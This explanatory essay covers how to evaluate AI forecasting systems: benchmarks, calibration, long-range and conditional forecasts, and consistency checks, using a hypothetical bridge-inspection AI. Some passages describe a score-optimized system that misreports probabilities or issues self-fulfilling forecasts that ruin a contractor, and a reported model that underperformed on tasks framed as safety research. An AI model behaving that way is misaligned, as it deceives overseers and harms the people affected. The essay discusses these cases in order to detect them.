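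Dominus thinks it is fair to read those two p-values without the correction, since other people had singled out both forecasters weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start. But the institute had picked Cassi because it was leading the same board, so any luck in Cassi's score helped get it chosen.

The test compared the 442 with the market price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the price they were given, so the analysis isn't quite right to say they lost to the price they were given. On 3,175 questions where Dominus knew both prices, the newer one was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one. An entry could therefore lose to the newer price while matching the older one, and more entries might beat the older price. Still, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better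 than someone who submitted the older price.

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still add information to the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) tested for this by adding each model's forecasts to a statistical model that already included the price. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds, this raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by an average of about 0.1% in relative terms. Superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%, but that figure comes from a single round in 2024. Vaticinus, which builds forecasting systems itself, studied mainly standard models. It found that outside entries with research tools did slightly better, though not reliably.

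Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system matched the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market-based trackers. The Federal Reserve makes about eight of these decisions a year, so the test can't show much about the AI or the people it competed against.

### People and bots on the same questions

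In FutureEval, people and machines answer the same questions at about the same time, so comparing them doesn't require a difficulty adjustment. The people are a team of ten Pros, forecasters whom Metaculus chooses for their records on its site. Wilson's *FutureEval spring results* (2026) describes this comparison on 99 questions in early 2026. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which addresses part of Good Judgment's complaint. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

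Metaculus picked the ten bots for the opposing team by their scores on 198 other questions, so a bot couldn't get in through luck on the shared ones. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score on each question was

$$100\times\ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability for what happened}}{\text{Pro team's probability for what happened}}$$

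If the Pros gave 60% to what happened and the bots gave 54%, the bots score −10.5. Zero means the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, brings the record up to date:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
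| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is calculated from the summer p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, an average gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would occur 93.5% of the time. This implies a standard error of about 3.2 points.

In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's Pros as leading AI forecasters by a large margin, but the 2026 results have made that claim out of date. Those results also make ForecastBench's parity finding more believable, because FutureEval reached a similar result with current human forecasters and no extrapolation.

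### Why "not significantly different" doesn't mean "equal"

A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are about equally good, or that there isn't enough data to tell them apart. The bots' score of −8.9 in the last quarter of 2024 wasn't significantly different from zero. That isn't good evidence that the bots had caught up, because the Pros clearly won the quarters before and after.

The interval is more informative than the p-value. The summer score of −0.26 is closer to zero than the spring score of −1.25, but its interval is wider and is consistent with either team being about six points better. The summer result is therefore weaker evidence that the teams are equal.

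An overseer who wants to claim equality for practical purposes should first decide how large a gap would matter to her. Suppose she chooses five points, which is about the difference between assigning 60% and 57% to the actual outcome. The spring interval supports her claim because all of it lies within five points of zero, but the summer interval extends beyond that range and so doesn't support it.

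In Dominus's analysis of ForecastBench, Cassi's adjusted score on market questions was 0.005 better than the superforecasters', but combining the two published intervals gives a range from 0.029 better to 0.020 worse. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues estimated in January that the superforecasters' overall lead of 0.017 represented about a year of AI progress.

An average near zero can also hide differences in how the teams forecast. In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, a split that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time if each question were a coin toss. But the Pros usually won by a little, and the bots made up most of the difference by winning many of their questions by larger margins. An overseer who mainly fears large errors might prefer the bots' pattern.

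A team of ten bots earned the score, and a department may not be able to buy such a team. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the Pro team. In summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, compared with nine in spring. Adding more bots didn't help; a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

### Places in an open tournament

Some companies cite their place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions that is open to people and bots. A bot from Preseen came third in spring 2026. On August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these rankings to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests.

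A forecaster's rank also depends on who it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, reports that one of the site's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But it was also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group. Most of the forecasters it beat in the full ranking had skipped many of the questions.

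### Accuracy relative to people, and calibration

An AI system can be as accurate as skilled people and still give probabilities that shouldn't be taken at face value. Suppose a panel of engineers gives each of 100 bridges an 80% chance of passing inspection, and 80 pass. The panel is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.160. An AI system called Gantry gives 80 of the bridges a 99% chance, and 69 of them pass. It gives the other 20 a 50% chance, and 11 pass. Gantry's Brier score is 0.158, about the same as the panel's. But a manager who relied on Gantry and skipped repairs on the bridges it rated at 99% would expect about one of those 80 to fail, when in fact 11 did.

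Judging calibration requires a calibration curve, which plots the share of claims that came true against the probability the system gave them. Neither headline result measures calibration. Cassi told the institute that it doesn't correct its forecasts afterwards because it finds current models broadly well calibrated, but this is a developer's assessment of its own method.

ForecastBench publishes individual forecasts, so an overseer can draw the calibration curves from them. The curves will probably be noisy in the middle, because about half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. The curve for the 2024 superforecasters would be even noisier, because they have only 57 resolved market questions. If 15 of those had forecasts near 80%, anywhere from 60% to 100% of the 15 events could easily happen even if the group were perfectly calibrated.

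She should also draw separate curves for questions with and without a market price. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A system that copied well-calibrated prices would also have a good curve, but it could be poorly calibrated on questions with no price to copy, such as one about a bridge.

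### Trading profits and other records from sellers

A forecasting company might also point to its trading profits. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) notes that people may be skeptical of what AI startups say about themselves. Profits are attractive evidence because a trader has to beat the market price to earn them, not just copy it. But a buyer can learn little about skill from the size of a profit without knowing how many bets produced it.

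Suppose a supplier buys 400 tickets at 60 cents each, every one on a different event, and each pays $1 if its event happens. If the prices are right, about 240 tickets should pay out. If 264 do, the supplier makes $24. If the events are independent, the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about $9.80, so a trader without skill would have less than a 1% chance of making at least $24. Now suppose the supplier puts the same $240 on one event at the same price. It has a 60% chance of making $160 without any skill, so this larger profit is much weaker evidence of skill.

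Even a huge profit can be meaningless if the account was chosen for its results. If 1,024 accounts each start with $100 and keep betting their whole balance on fair coin tosses at even odds, on average one of them will win ten times in a row and finish with $102,400. A supplier could show only that account and report its balance accurately, even though the profit came from luck.

To make a trading record checkable, the supplier should announce the accounts and a start date in advance, then release complete exchange statements, including losing trades, fees, deposits and withdrawals. It should also release the probability its system gave before each trade. Otherwise, the profit might come from reacting quickly to news, exploiting price differences between two exchanges or a human's choice of which forecasts to bet on, none of which would help with bridges. The probabilities would also let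 an outsider check calibration, although only on the events the supplier chose to trade.

Sellers of human forecasts should meet the same standard. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the market, with Alaska still provisional. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the winner 52% and the market gave him 43%. If he had lost, their lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. Races held on the same day may also share a national swing, so these 16 results may provide less evidence than 16 independent ones would.

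### What a good record justifies

A strong public record is a good reason to rely on the same system for similar questions over a similar period. FutureEval's spring questions covered topics such as company filings, petrol prices and elections, and they resolved within about five months. ForecastBench's questions cover periods from a week to ten years, but Good Judgment notes that most of those resolved so far are short-range. Neither record is much evidence yet of how well an AI can predict whether a bridge will last another 30 years.

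It can be hard to tell which system a record belongs to. FutureEval lets outside developers change their bots during a season, so even one season's score may cover several versions. A supplier should be able to say which version produced the score, whether it had access to market prices, and whether a customer would get the same setup.

If Gantry had such a record, the head of maintenance could reasonably use Gantry to forecast whether a contractor will file to go public by March. For bridge inspections, the record would only justify shortlisting Gantry and testing it on her own bridges.

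## Forecasts that resolve late or belong to a new kind of question

In July 2026 Alexander asked FutureSearch, a commercial AI forecaster, how likely the rate of colds was to fall by half by 2040. It answered 7% and cited 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question.

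The agreement shows that 7% is a normal answer for a skilled forecaster in 2026, but all three could be making the same mistake. The public records of AI forecasters can't establish whether 7% is right either, since they come mostly from questions that resolved within weeks or months.

Even the result in 2040 will be weak evidence about the forecast. A "no" has a 93% probability if the true chance was 7% and an 80% probability if it was 20%, so it would favor 7% over 20% by less than 1.2 to 1. FutureSearch's system also warned that the US doesn't routinely track colds across the whole population, so there may not be a clear result.

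The head of maintenance has a similar problem. Gantry has forecast the results of hundreds of inspections, and now she wants to know which bridges will still be safe in 30 years.

### What it takes to carry a record over

To apply Gantry's record to these new questions, she has to assume that its errors on them will resemble its errors on the old ones. For calibration, the assumption is that for every probability *p*,

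$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{Gantry says } p,\ \text{new question}) = P(\text{true} \mid \text{Gantry says } p,\ \text{old question})$$

No amount of data on the old questions can prove this. But she can check whether it already fails in the data she has by plotting Gantry's error against how far ahead it was forecasting, with a separate line for each topic.

Raw Brier scores would make a misleading plot. Few bridges fail within a year and many fail within 30, so the base rate moves toward 50% and the scores get worse even if Gantry's skill doesn't change. She should plot the share of the base rate's error that Gantry removes:

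$$\text{skill} = 1-\frac{\text{Gantry's Brier score}}{\text{base rate's Brier score}}$$

Suppose Gantry's skill is 40% at one month, 35% at two, 30% at four and 25% at eight. It falls five points each time the horizon doubles. Thirty years is about eight and a half doublings from one month, so Gantry will have no skill left by then if the line stays straight, though it could bend in either direction. She can't use the plot to work out how good the 30-year forecasts are, but it shows that she shouldn't treat them like the monthly ones.

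Questions with distant deadlines also tend to be about different subjects from those with near deadlines. To separate the effect of distance from that of subject, she should have Gantry forecast the same inspections two years, one year and one month ahead.

Forecasters who are accurate on one topic can be inaccurate on another, even when the deadlines are the same. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that predicted the course of AI several years ahead. The essay's technical forecasts, such as chatbots developing into agents, mostly came true, but its forecasts about politics and culture mostly didn't. Nardo argues that extrapolating trends works well for technical progress but can give the wrong answer about politics.

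People may be tempted to notice these limits only when they dislike a forecast. Alexander also asked the two AI systems about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, which his own movement supports. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance, and he decided that they probably aren't good at this kind of question. He may be right, though he admits that dismissing these forecasts looks bad. An overseer can avoid the problem by deciding which kinds of question a record covers before she sees any answers.

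### People forecasting 25 years ahead

Humans have been forecasting for longer than AIs, but few of their old long-range forecasts can be scored. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy studied past attempts and found that many forecasts were too vague to judge, and that sometimes the data needed to check them no longer existed. A post quoting the study, *How feasible is long range forecasting*, adds that the forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence.

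*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is one exception. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and other well-educated forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change. The last questions resolved in 2022.

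The table gives the Brier scores. The base-rate forecaster had the unfair advantage of knowing how often such changes would turn out to happen.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
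| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists still removed about half of the base rate's error at 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear in that time and 9% to the others. On borders, specialists were no better than anyone else, and forecasters removed about a third of the base rate's error at ten years but only about an eighth at 25.

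This is better than Tetlock had expected. In a 2015 passage that *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* quotes, he wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit.

But the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance. Of the countries on the list, only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Pakistan's tests in 1998 followed India's, so the specialists' success depends on something like two independent events.

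A single event could have reversed the study's ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, and a reader of their record would have concluded that the less knowledgeable group should be trusted about nuclear war.

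*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* illustrates the same problem with a pandemic that has a 2% chance of starting each year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. Until a pandemic comes, the second has the better record, so anyone choosing by track record will pick the forecaster who thinks pandemics are impossible. There is about an even chance that no pandemic will come for 34 years.

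Some long-range forecasts can fail a test today. If the risk of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one event in *T* periods is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

If Gantry gives a bridge a 10% chance of failing within five years, a constant risk implies a 41% chance within 25. A 20% forecast would make sense only if there were a reason to expect the bridge to get safer as it ages. When Tetlock's forecasters gave an event a chance of 10% or more over five years, most of them raised the figure too little for longer periods. Even if a system's forecasts are consistent across periods, its five-year figure could still be wrong.

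### Forecasts of AI progress

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity up to 2100 and shorter-range questions on related topics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both badly underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that language models reached on three standard tests:

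| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These four results all depended on how fast language models improved, so someone who got that wrong would have done badly on every row. The results would favor the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1 only if they were independent.

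The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. An overseer who learned from the AI questions to adjust every technology forecast toward faster progress would have made the hydrogen forecasts worse.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple programs, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The head of maintenance should therefore compare Gantry's long-range forecasts with those of a program that assumes each bridge will keep deteriorating at its present rate. If Gantry's forecasts aren't more accurate, she can use the program instead and save the money.

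The tournament's organizers found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on the early, short-range questions and how much risk that person saw by 2100. They had hoped this accuracy would show whose views about the distant future to trust, but the skilled forecasters disagreed with each other about the long run as much as the unskilled ones did. Short-range skill may still be useful for long-range questions, but following the forecasters with the best records wouldn't have settled this disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither changed the other's mind by much.

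Forecasters kept underestimating AI after that. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

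A single surprise of this kind proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But Todd collects many others, including his own. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

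Some forecasters missed by less. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median forecast among 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040. That forecast scores well, although with a deadline so far away, it is little evidence of whether the experts expected this in 2026. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output. Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is anything to explain.

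Todd's explanation of his errors is more useful than the list of them. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between it and the slower one, but the faster trend continued. He also hadn't appreciated that, on the curve these scores follow, going from 10% to 20% is the same size step as going from 2% to 4%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

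Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested language models on quantities whose growth accelerates but could suddenly stop, as in financial bubbles and epidemics. The more capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of possible outcomes. So a system that outranks its rivals on everyday questions could still do worse than them on these.

The forecast about colds depends on AI progress too. FutureSearch's system called halving them by 2040 an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". If AI speeds up medical research a lot, 7% may be far too low. Many forecasts that reach into the 2040s rest on an unstated forecast about AI, and an overseer can make it explicit by asking for two probabilities, one assuming fast AI progress and one assuming slow.

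### Indicators that settle sooner

Instead of waiting 30 years, the head of maintenance can look for something that will happen in the next three and bears on the answer. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a systematic way to find such indicators. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and asked each which earlier events would change their estimate most. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

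A good indicator has to be both informative and reasonably likely. Suppose Gantry gives a bridge an 80% chance of lasting 30 years. It gives a 30% chance to a sensor finding serious corrosion within three years, and if that happens, it will lower its 80% to 50%. To be coherent, it must then plan to raise its forecast to about 93% if the sensor finds nothing:

$$0.3 \times 50\% + 0.7 \times 92.9\% = 80\%$$

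By Gantry's figures, learning the sensor's result would improve its expected Brier score on the 30-year question by

$$0.3\,(0.5-0.8)^2+0.7\,(0.929-0.8)^2\approx 0.039$$

Gantry's expected score is now 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the sensor would remove about 24% of the error. An earthquake that would lower Gantry's forecast to 5% is much more dramatic, but it has only a 0.5% chance of happening, so waiting to see whether it does would remove less than 2% of the error.

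McCaslin and colleagues also scored how informative their questions were, as a percentage of the maximum possible, and compared some of them with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. Their best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, scored 6.3%. The best popular question, about the success of a research program to control very advanced AI, scored 0.28%.

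These figures measure how much eight people expected to change their minds. Nobody can check whether they will until the questions start to resolve in 2030, and all eight could be wrong about what the indicators mean. Similarly, if Gantry forecasts the bridge's corrosion correctly, the head of maintenance learns that it can forecast corrosion, but the claim that corrosion lowers the bridge's chance of lasting 30 years from 80% to 50% is still untested. She should get that estimate from engineers who have studied old bridges, not from Gantry alone.

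The method is also slow and expensive. McCaslin and colleagues needed more than 20 interviews, and they suggest a cheaper version could use fewer questions or have language models write them. For a single decision about bridges, an experienced inspector might be able to name the two or three indicators that matter in one conversation.

### Models that have read only old text

Another way to avoid the wait is to have the model forecast from a past date, since the outcomes are already known. But an ordinary language model may have been trained on text that contains the answers. Eliseev and Seleznev raise this problem in *Fake Date Tests* for economists who test models on past inflation and interest rates.

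A developer could instead train a model from scratch, using only text from before a chosen date. A model trained on nothing written after 1990 could forecast which bridges would still be in service in 2020, and the head of maintenance could score those 30-year forecasts the same day. A model with a 1997 cutoff could answer the questions that Tetlock gave his forecasters that year, and its 25-year forecasts could be compared directly with theirs.

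It is hard to keep later information out of such a model. A scanned book from 1985 may have a foreword from 2005, and the examples that developers use to teach a model to answer questions are usually modern. Questions written afterwards can also contain hints about what happened, such as a question set in 1988 about whether the Soviet Union will survive.

Even a clean result would be about a different system from Gantry. There is much less old text than new, so a model trained only on old text will usually be weaker, and Gantry might do well at 30 years even if that model does badly. Good results from the model would be encouraging evidence that text contains enough information for such forecasts, at least over that stretch of history. But the same budget cuts and changes in traffic affected every bridge in the test, so the results would be far from independent.

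### Worlds that can be replayed

A real event happens only once, so a forecaster who gave it a 70% chance never finds out whether that was the real chance. In a simulation, a tester can run the same situation many times and count how often the event occurs.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) does this with Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations build cities, make treaties and fight. The researchers let the computer play eight games, each with five civilizations, and paused them at turn 60. They then continued each game 1,000 separate times to turn 210. They gave 24 language models a written report of the position at turn 60, including the history so far and who was at war with whom, and asked for the probabilities of later events.

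If an event happens in 600 of the 1,000 continuations, its probability is 60%, give or take about 1.5 points, so this one question is enough to show that a forecast of 70% is clearly wrong. Real questions have only one outcome each. A tester would need about 590 independent ones to show that a forecaster who was always ten points too high was worse than one who was exactly right. This figure assumes the same standards as for a comparison with a market.

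Replays also let researchers study a kind of question that decision makers care about more than simple forecasts. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. A causal forecast estimates what difference an action would make. An event can be more likely in cases where an action is taken, even though the action itself makes the event less likely.

Suppose the department has 20 weak bridges and 80 sound ones, and that closing a lane to reduce the load halves the chance of failure on any bridge. Inspectors close a lane mostly where they are worried:

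| | Bridges | Chance of failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, lane closed | 15 | 20% | 3 |
| Weak, all lanes open | 5 | 40% | 2 |
| Sound, lane closed | 5 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Sound, all lanes open | 75 | 2% | 1.5 |

About 15% of the bridges with a closed lane will fail, compared with about 4% of the others. If Gantry doesn't know which bridges are weak, 15% is the correct conditional forecast when the head of maintenance asks for the chance of failure if a lane is closed. She might then keep every lane open, which would raise the expected number of failures from about 6.6 to 9.6. Closing a lane on every bridge would lower it to 4.8.

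In Freeciv, a tester can measure both quantities. To find the conditional probability that a civilization loses its capital if it goes to war, the tester takes the continuations where it went to war and counts how often it lost its capital. To find the effect of war, the tester loads the game saved at turn 60, starts a war in one copy and not in the other, and replays both.

AI may be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. An overseer therefore shouldn't trust a system's advice about what would happen if she acted just because it has a good record on ordinary questions.

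Companies already sell such advice. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* accepts that conditional questions measure correlation, and limits its causal forecasts to cases that meet four conditions: one person makes the decision alone, the system knows everything relevant about the situation, the decision will come soon, and it will be hard to undo. The first two conditions address the problem in the lane example. If Gantry has the whole inspection file and the head of maintenance decides from that file alone, her decision to close a lane gives Gantry no new information about the bridge. It could if she had also had a worrying phone call from an inspector.

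Another approach Alexander describes is to make a separate forecast for every combination of the circumstances that might influence both the decision and the result. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for an AI. He knows of no studies of how well this works, and it can't correct for a circumstance that nobody thought to include.

Freeciv is much simpler than the world, so a system that forecasts it well may not forecast bridges well. Alexander hopes, more modestly, that the gap between a system's ordinary and causal forecasts will be about the same in both. This also assumes that a record in one setting carries over to another, and it needs to be checked separately. For bridges, the department could run an engineering model of each structure repeatedly under thousands of random loads and winters. If Gantry's forecasts failed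 that test, the error could be in Gantry or in the engineering model.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

All these tests assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. But the head of maintenance sends crews to the bridges that Gantry rates as unlikely to pass, so its forecasts affect which bridges pass. If Gantry gives each of 20 bridges a 40% chance of passing, crews repair them, and 19 pass, its record will look terrible even though its warnings were correct and useful.

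Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences its own outcome. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions With Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) showed that proper scoring rules, which normally reward honesty, don't guarantee it for these forecasts. A forecaster who wants the best expected score will generally report a different probability from the one it believes will be correct once the forecast is released.

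Take a bridge that has a 70% chance of passing as it is and a 98% chance if a crew visits first. The department sends a crew whenever Gantry's forecast is below 80%. Then no accurate forecast is possible:

| Gantry's forecast | Crew sent? | Actual chance of passing | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | 98% | 0.098 |
| 79% | Yes | 98% | 0.056 |
| 80% | No | 70% | 0.220 |
| 98% | No | 70% | 0.288 |

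Among whole-percentage forecasts, 79% gives Gantry the best expected score, even though Gantry knows that reporting it will make the chance 98%. The Brier score is still proper in the ordinary sense, but the proof that an honest forecast gets the best expected score assumes that *p* doesn't depend on the forecast.

A forecast can also make itself true. Suppose a contractor's lenders follow Gantry's forecasts. If Gantry forecasts a 10% chance that the contractor will go bankrupt, they keep lending and the chance is 10%. If Gantry forecasts 99%, they withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the expected Brier score is 0.09 for the first and 0.0099 for the second. Lower is better, so a system optimized only for its score would forecast 99% and ruin the contractor while keeping an excellent record.

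Training on past events doesn't reward a system for influencing the outcomes it forecasts, because its forecasts can't change those events. The risk arises when a supplier keeps training the system on the results of forecasts that customers have acted on.

Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial remedy for yes-or-no questions. If the forecast's influence is limited, scoring rules can be designed so that the best report is as close as desired to one that is accurate after publication. They also proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

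More simply, an overseer can ask Gantry for two forecasts per bridge, one with a crew and one without, which here would be 98% and 70%. As *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* points out, a forecast about what will happen if nobody acts can't be scored once somebody has acted. So she should send crews to a random half of the bridges where a visit is optional, and score each forecast on the bridges where its condition was met. This also tests whether Gantry is right about the effect of sending a crew. If nobody needs to act on a forecast yet, she can have an outsider keep it sealed until the result is in.

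### Records from a different setting

A system's performance may also depend on the apparent purpose of the task. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models performed worse on tasks framed as safety research.

The head of maintenance can look for such differences by mixing test questions into Gantry's ordinary work, with the same wording and tools, and comparing the scores with the official test scores. She should also vary the stated purpose of a few requests. If Gantry forecasts the same bridges less accurately when the request mentions a safety review than when it mentions a budget, then its record on budget questions isn't good evidence of its accuracy in the safety review.

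## Questions nobody can check directly

The head of maintenance can wait 30 years to see whether a bridge lasts, but she can never observe whether a bridge she closed last winter would have collapsed if she had left it open. Gantry may also give her answers that nobody in the department could have worked out, such as which combination of wind and traffic is most dangerous to a suspension bridge. An answer that was hard to find may still be possible to check, so she should look for a way to check it before deciding that there isn't one.

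### Answers that are hard to find but cheap to check

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. At 17 million lines, the proof was too long for anyone to check by reading, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. Those checks did not depend on how sure Alpöge or Claude felt.

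A small program at the core of Lean accepts a proof step only if it follows from the rules of logic. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions, but this takes far less reading than checking the whole proof.

Some claims about bridges are also quick to check. If Gantry reports a crack in a particular weld, an inspector can look at that weld in an hour, even if Gantry had to search a million photographs to find it. A report that a bridge has no cracks takes much longer to check, because the inspector has to look everywhere. The head of maintenance should therefore ask Gantry for locations, calculations and documents whenever it can supply them. She can have an engineer redo the load calculation behind a 30-year forecast, even though the forecast itself can't be proved.

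### Why expert agreement is a weak substitute

Using expert opinion as the answer key is risky when a question has no easy check, as a recent event in computer science shows. The 3-SAT problem asks whether a list of conditions, each involving up to three yes-or-no choices, can all hold at once. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve it must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of choices. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on this hypothesis. As Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof that a computer checked in Lean.

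Suppose an overseer had compared two systems in September, one that gave the hypothesis a 97% probability and one that gave it 40%. If she had marked the hypothesis "true" because most researchers relied on it, the first system would have had a Brier score of 0.0009 and the second 0.36. The hypothesis was false, so the correct scores were 0.94 and 0.16.

One refutation doesn't show how often experts are wrong. Their agreement is good evidence when they reached it by separate lines of reasoning, but weaker when they all started from the same unproved assumption. A language model that learned from their writing may share that assumption, so its agreement adds little evidence.

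### Asking related questions

For the questions that remain, the easiest test is to check whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose Gantry gives a bridge a 35% chance of closing permanently by 2030 and a 30% chance of closing permanently by 2035. A bridge that has closed permanently by 2030 has also closed by 2035, so the second figure can't be lower than the first. The head of maintenance can tell that Gantry has made a mistake without waiting to see whether the bridge closes.

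*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general procedure. The tester finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, asks the system each one separately, and looks for answers that break the relation. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

Even very strong systems fail such checks, including Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling can't change who is winning, but in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions it moved Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search designed to provoke large failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A violation therefore shows that a particular answer is bad, but the system can still be excellent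 overall.

Fluri and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to consider each question together with its opposite. The share of serious failures on pairs of opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. If a supplier tunes Gantry to pass the checks the supplier knows about, Gantry may not improve on the others, so the head of maintenance should keep some of her checks private.

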